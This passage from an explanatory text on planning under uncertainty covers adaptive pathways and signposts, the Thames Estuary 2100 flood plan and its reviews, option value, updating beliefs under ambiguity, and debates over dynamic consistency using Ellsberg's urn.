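| Raise the lake to +0.6 m in spring and adapt the infrastructure | 2070–2090 |
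| Raise the lake to +1.1 m in spring and adapt the infrastructure | After 2100 |
| Switch to crops that tolerate drought or salt | After 2100 |

The government has little reason to start with either of the last two actions, because it may never need them and can still take them later. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest starting with flexible water levels and more efficient water use, which people with different political views could accept. Meanwhile, building rules would keep it possible to raise the lake later, and research would prepare the new crops.

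Signposts are much more useful when they change gradually, as sea level, population and the area under each crop do, because planners can detect a trend sooner. Peak river flows vary so much from year to year that a change in the climate could take decades to show up in them.

The dates are less certain than they look on the map. Haasnoot and colleagues relied on expert judgement and early model results, and assumed that the climate and the economy would change at a constant rate. Newer results suggested that their pathways actually met a stricter target of one shortage in 100 years. With a target of one shortage in ten years, the current policy might last about 50 years instead of 30. The choice of target therefore mattered more than the first round of improvements, which added about ten years.

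A trigger also has to allow for the time it takes to act. Suppose the electricity company's existing power stations are sufficient until demand is 20 percent above today's level, and a new unit takes three years to build. The company reaches this tipping point in about six years if demand grows by 3 percent a year, and in about 18 years if it grows by 1 percent. Three years of growth at 3 percent add 9.3 percent, so to be safe the company has to start building when demand is just under 10 percent above today's level. If growth turns out to be 1 percent, the unit will be ready almost six years too early. Tracking the growth rate as a second signpost would reduce that waste.

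### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

England's Environment Agency has used an adaptive plan against tidal flooding in London and the rest of the Thames Estuary since 2012. According to the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), the plan assumes that the sea will rise by 90 centimetres by 2100 but can be adapted to a rise of up to 2.7 metres. It has ten indicators of change. According to the agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, it rewrites the plan every ten years and checks indicators every five, including the number of homes, the condition of the flood defences and the habitat for wildlife.

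The ten-year review came out in 2021. According to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100) monitoring reviews*, sea level rise had accelerated over the last few decades. Most defences were still in good condition but deteriorating faster because of climate change. The plan was protecting 1.42 million people, compared with 1.25 million in the earlier summary. The agency also concluded that it needed to better understand how to manage the Thames Barrier, the row of movable gates that closes the river to high tides.

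Reviews can also reveal mistakes in the plan itself. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* reports that the projected loss of intertidal habitat by 2105 was corrected from 1,200 to 598 hectares. The new version also sets out more clearly who has to do what, after partner organisations complained that this was vague.

The Environment Agency added a 15-year review to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) collection on 6 August 2026. Later that month, RIA Novosti's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report in which unnamed officials said that the Thames Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, rather than in 2070 as originally expected. The gates have closed more than 220 times since 1983, and the officials said that heavy use had worn them out faster and interfered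 with repairs. The officials expect 50 closures a year by 2035.

The number of closures is a good signpost because closures are easy to count and directly connected to wear on the gates, but planners need to choose the trigger carefully. RIA Novosti reports 50 closures for 2013–14, nearly a quarter of the total since 1983. A rule that called for a new barrier after any year with 50 closures would have required one two decades before officials expect that number to be normal. An average over several years would avoid this false alarm but respond later to a real change.

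The Thames plan is good evidence that an organisation can keep up regular reviews for well over a decade and learn from them. Nobody ran a fixed plan alongside it, so there is no comparison to show that London is better protected than it would have been under one. Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledge that planning methods in general have this problem.

### The value of waiting under risk

A review is valuable only if the planner can still change course. So far, the payoffs for plan B have assumed that the electricity company builds its small units on a fixed timetable. Suppose there are two units, and the company builds the first now and the second in five years. If by then it knows which scenario it is in, it can cancel the second unit when demand is low. The payoffs in millions are:

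| Plan | High demand | Medium demand | Low demand | Expected payoff with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unit only | 40 | 35 | 18 | 31.0 |
| Both units on a fixed timetable (plan B) | 70 | 45 | 10 | 41.7 |
| First unit, then decide | 70 | 45 | 18 | 44.3 |
| Large plant (plan A) | 120 | 50 | −40 | 43.3 |

Being able to cancel saves 8 million in one scenario out of three, so it is worth about 2.7 million on average, which economists call the option value. Here that is enough to make the small units a better choice than the large plant, even for a planner with no aversion to risk or ambiguity.

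More risk makes the option to cancel the second unit more valuable. The unit adds 30 million under high demand and 10 million under medium demand, and loses 8 million under low demand. If it added 40 million under high demand and lost 18 million under low demand, its average contribution would be the same, but the option to cancel would be worth 6 million, because the company would keep the larger gain and avoid the larger loss.

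This works only if building is hard to undo, as Ilut and Schneider point out about wait-and-see behaviour under risk. If the company could sell an unwanted unit for what it cost, it could build both now and sell one later.

The signpost also has to be accurate. Suppose the company sees only an indicator that is right about low demand with probability q, whether or not demand is low. If the company cancels the second unit after every warning, it saves 8 million when the warning is right but gives up 10 or 30 million when it is wrong. With equal weights, the indicator has to be right more than 83 percent of the time to be worth using, and about 94 percent of the time for the small units to be a better choice than the large plant. If the indicator is right only 80 percent of the time, the company should build the second unit whatever it shows.

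### When ambiguity ends a wait

Ambiguity can also have the opposite effect, as in Kiyohiko Nishimura and Hiroyuki Ozaki's 2004 job search model.

Suppose a worker earns $45,000 and is offered a better job. They can take it, or turn it down and wait for one more offer. If that second offer is worse than their present job, they stay where they are. They value every dollar equally.

| Next offer | Value of waiting |
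|---|---|
| $60,000 or $40,000, equally likely | $52,500 |
| More risk: $70,000 or $30,000, equally likely | $57,500 |
| More ambiguity: $60,000 or $40,000, with a 40 to 60 percent chance of the higher one | $51,000 |

The worker accepts any current offer above the figure in the second column. In the first case, they would turn down $52,000 and accept $55,000. With more risk, they would also turn down $55,000, because they lose nothing from a very bad offer and gain more from a very good one. Under ambiguity, they plan for a 40 percent chance of the good offer and accept $52,000.

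The effect of ambiguity depends on which choice exposes the planner to it. The worker knows the wage on offer but not what waiting would bring, so ambiguity is a reason to accept. The electricity company is unsure about demand and would be stuck with the large plant if demand turned out to be low, so ambiguity is a reason to wait. If the chance of low demand could be anywhere from 23 to 43 percent, the plan to build one unit and then decide has a worst-case value of 39.1 million, compared with 35.7 million for the fixed timetable and 27.3 million for the large plant. This ambiguity raises the value of the option to cancel from 2.7 million to 3.5 million. But if the company knew its demand and was unsure whether the regulator would still allow new plants in five years, ambiguity would be a reason to build now.

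Greater risk makes waiting more valuable when the planner can turn down bad outcomes and keep good ones. If the worker had to take the next offer, the extra risk would make no difference, and waiting would be worth $50,000 in both of the first two rows.

### Updating a belief set

In the examples above, the company either learns the scenario exactly or learns nothing. Usually it gets partial evidence. A planner with a single probability revises it by Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

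new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if true) / (chance of the evidence if false)

A planner with a belief set can apply the rule to each belief separately. Suppose the chance of low demand lies between 23 and 43 percent, and an indicator known to be right 80 percent of the time gives a warning. A warning is four times as likely if demand is low, so the planner multiplies the odds of low demand in each belief by four. The range becomes about 55 to 75 percent. Low demand now looks much more likely, but the range is about as wide as before. After three independent warnings, it runs from 95 to 98 percent. A warning and an all-clear cancel out, leaving the original range.

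Evidence can also widen the range if nobody knows how reliable it is. Suppose the company starts with a single probability of one third for low demand, and a consultant it has never used before reports that demand will be low. The consultant might be right anywhere from 50 to 90 percent of the time. At 50 percent, the report is no better than a coin toss, so the chance of low demand stays at 33 percent. At 90 percent, it rises to 82 percent. With the extra information, the company has gone from a single probability to a range of almost 50 points.

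### Why bad news has more effect

If the same consultant had instead reported that demand would not be low, the probability of low demand would range from 5 to 33 percent. For a company that has built the large plant, the worst case after this good news is that the consultant is useless, whereas after bad news it is that the consultant is right 90 percent of the time.

If the report has no bearing on whether demand is high or medium, those two stay equally likely. The table uses this assumption to show how the report affects the plant's value, in millions, for an ambiguity-averse company and for one that treats the consultant as right 70 percent of the time, the middle of the range.

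| | Before the report | After a warning | After an all-clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of 70% | 43.3 | 17.7 | 62.9 |
| Accuracy of 50–90%, worst case | 43.3 | −17.3 | 43.3 |

The company with the single estimate responds to both the warning and the all-clear, while the ambiguity-averse company responds strongly to the warning and not at all to the all-clear. Ilut and Schneider report that this kind of asymmetry helps explain patterns in company-level and economy-wide data.

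Whether news is bad depends on what the planner owns. A company that had invested in home batteries, which earn most when demand is low, would ignore the warning and worry about the all-clear. The tendency to give bad news more weight also depends on doubt about the source's reliability. If a company knew that the indicator was right 80 percent of the time, it would have no reason to trust warnings more than all-clears. Planners can therefore reduce the problem by checking an indicator against past data before they rely on it.

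Even the prospect of an unreliable report can make a company worse off by its own estimate. Before the consultant reports, the chance of a warning is between 37 and 50 percent. If the company assumes the worst case at each stage, as in the recursive form of the multiple priors model, it puts the chance of a warning at 50 percent and then treats the warning as fully reliable. Its valuation of a plant it can no longer change falls from 43.3 million to 13.0 million, so it would pay to cancel the report.

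### Choosers who break their own plans

Al-Najjar and Weinstein regard behaviour like this as the main reason to reject ambiguity aversion. An expected utility maximiser carries out the plans they make and never loses by receiving free information, because they can always ignore it. Someone with a belief set may abandon their plans or be made worse off by free information.

Ellsberg's three-colour urn shows the difficulty. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the chooser wins $100 whatever they do. If not, they win $100 by correctly naming it as red or black. The chooser values money in proportion to its amount and considers every mixture of black and yellow possible.

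1. *Before the draw*, planning to say "red" wins on red or yellow, which has a chance of at least one third. Planning to say "black" wins on black or yellow, which has a chance of exactly two thirds. The worst-case values are $33.33 and $66.67, so the chooser plans to say "black".
2. *After learning that the ball is not yellow*, the chooser updates each belief. If all 60 balls are black, the chance of red is one third. If none are, it is 1. "Red" therefore wins at least one time in three, while "black" might never win. The chooser now says "red".

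The chooser knew from the start that yellow might be ruled out and that they would then want to change their mind. The yellow balls had made up for the unknown number of black ones, and ruling out yellow removes that hedge.

A chooser who foresees changing their mind can avoid it by naming a colour before hearing anything about the ball. They value choosing without information at $66.67 and choosing with it at $33.33, so they would pay up to $33.33 not to be told.

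Alternatively, they can stick to the plan, but then costs they have already paid affect their choices. Suppose yellow wins $100 only if the chooser has bought an extra ticket for $30. The best plan is to say "black" with the ticket, for a worst-case value of $36.67, and "red" without it, for $33.33. The chooser therefore buys the ticket at $30, but would not at $40. Once they learn that the ball is not yellow, they face the same bet whether or not they bought the ticket. Yet a chooser who sticks to the plan says "black" if they paid for the ticket and "red" if they did not. Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out that economists normally call this the sunk cost fallacy.

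### Replies to the objection

Marciano Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two out of three ain't bad*, accepts the examples and denies that they reveal irrationality. He lists three properties that a theory of choice over time might have:

- it allows any attitude to ambiguity;
- later choices depend only on what can still happen;
- people carry out the plans they made.

A theory of choice can fully satisfy any two of the following properties, but not all three: sensitivity to ambiguity, dynamic consistency (carrying out the plan chosen at the start), and consequentialism (ignoring outcomes that are no longer possible when revising a plan). Expected utility satisfies dynamic consistency and consequentialism by giving up sensitivity to ambiguity.

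Siniscalchi would give up the third. His chooser predicts their own later choices and picks the best plan that they will actually follow. He argues that the person in the urn example refuses information because only choosing blind lets them commit to "black", not because they dislike information. If they could commit to a complete plan in advance, information could never hurt, since they could plan to ignore it.

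He also changes the example so that information is useful. Suppose someone choosing without information can take a bet that wins on red or yellow, or one that wins only on black. The first bet is better, with a worst-case value of $33.33. With information and a binding plan, they could say "black" if the ball is not yellow and still collect on yellow, which is worth $66.67. Without a binding plan, they would switch to "red", which brings the value back to $33.33 and cancels the entire gain from the information.

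Al-Najjar and Weinstein answer that commitment makes sense against cravings, as when a smoker throws away their cigarettes, because cravings have a physical cause. They see a belief set as a thinking aid that the chooser made up and can change if it leads them into trouble. Siniscalchi doubts that anyone can usefully make this distinction. He also says that theorists should study only preferences that people still hold after thinking them over, and that for such people the inconsistency is a fact to plan around.

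This reply shows that the behaviour can be coherent, but only by a weak standard. Siniscalchi requires rational preferences only to be transitive (someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C) and never to lead to a plan that is worse in every state than another available plan. Many people would expect more from a company that spends its shareholders' money. However, companies can commit themselves far more easily than a person in an urn experiment, by signing contracts or by publishing a trigger and the action that will follow.

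Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff give up the second property instead. In their approach, the chooser updates only those beliefs that support carrying out the original plan. Siniscalchi considers this logically sound, since the approach is meant to depend on the past, but he shares some of the critics' unease. Two people who start with the same beliefs and receive the same information could end up with different views of how ambiguous the situation is, only because they faced different choices earlier.

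Epstein and Schneider keep the second and third properties and restrict the belief set. They require rectangularity, which means the set must contain every combination of a belief about the first stage with a belief about what follows. In the urn, the chance of yellow runs from 0 to two thirds, and the chance of red if the ball is not yellow runs from one third to 1. Combining these gives a larger set, in which the worst case for "black" before the draw is no yellow balls and no black ones. The plan to say "black" is then worth nothing and the plan to say "red" is still worth $33.33, so the chooser says "red" at both stages.

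The larger set of beliefs keeps the chooser's plans consistent, but it includes a belief in which yellow has a chance of two thirds and red only one ninth, although the chooser knows that a third of the balls are red. With this set, the chooser also no longer makes the choice that most people make in Ellsberg's experiment, which the theory was meant to explain.

Satisfying the condition sacrifices little when each period brings new ambiguity that has little to do with the last, as with productivity in Ilut and Schneider's model of the economy. It sacrifices more when the planner knows something that connects the stages. The electricity company's forecasters agree that medium demand has a one-third chance. Suppose the chance of low demand is between 23 and 43 percent, and the company will learn in year ten only whether demand is going to be high. To satisfy the condition, it would have to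 let the chance of medium demand vary from 25 to 45 percent, and so discard the one thing its forecasters agree on. To avoid this, it can decide now what it will do in year ten and commit to that decision.
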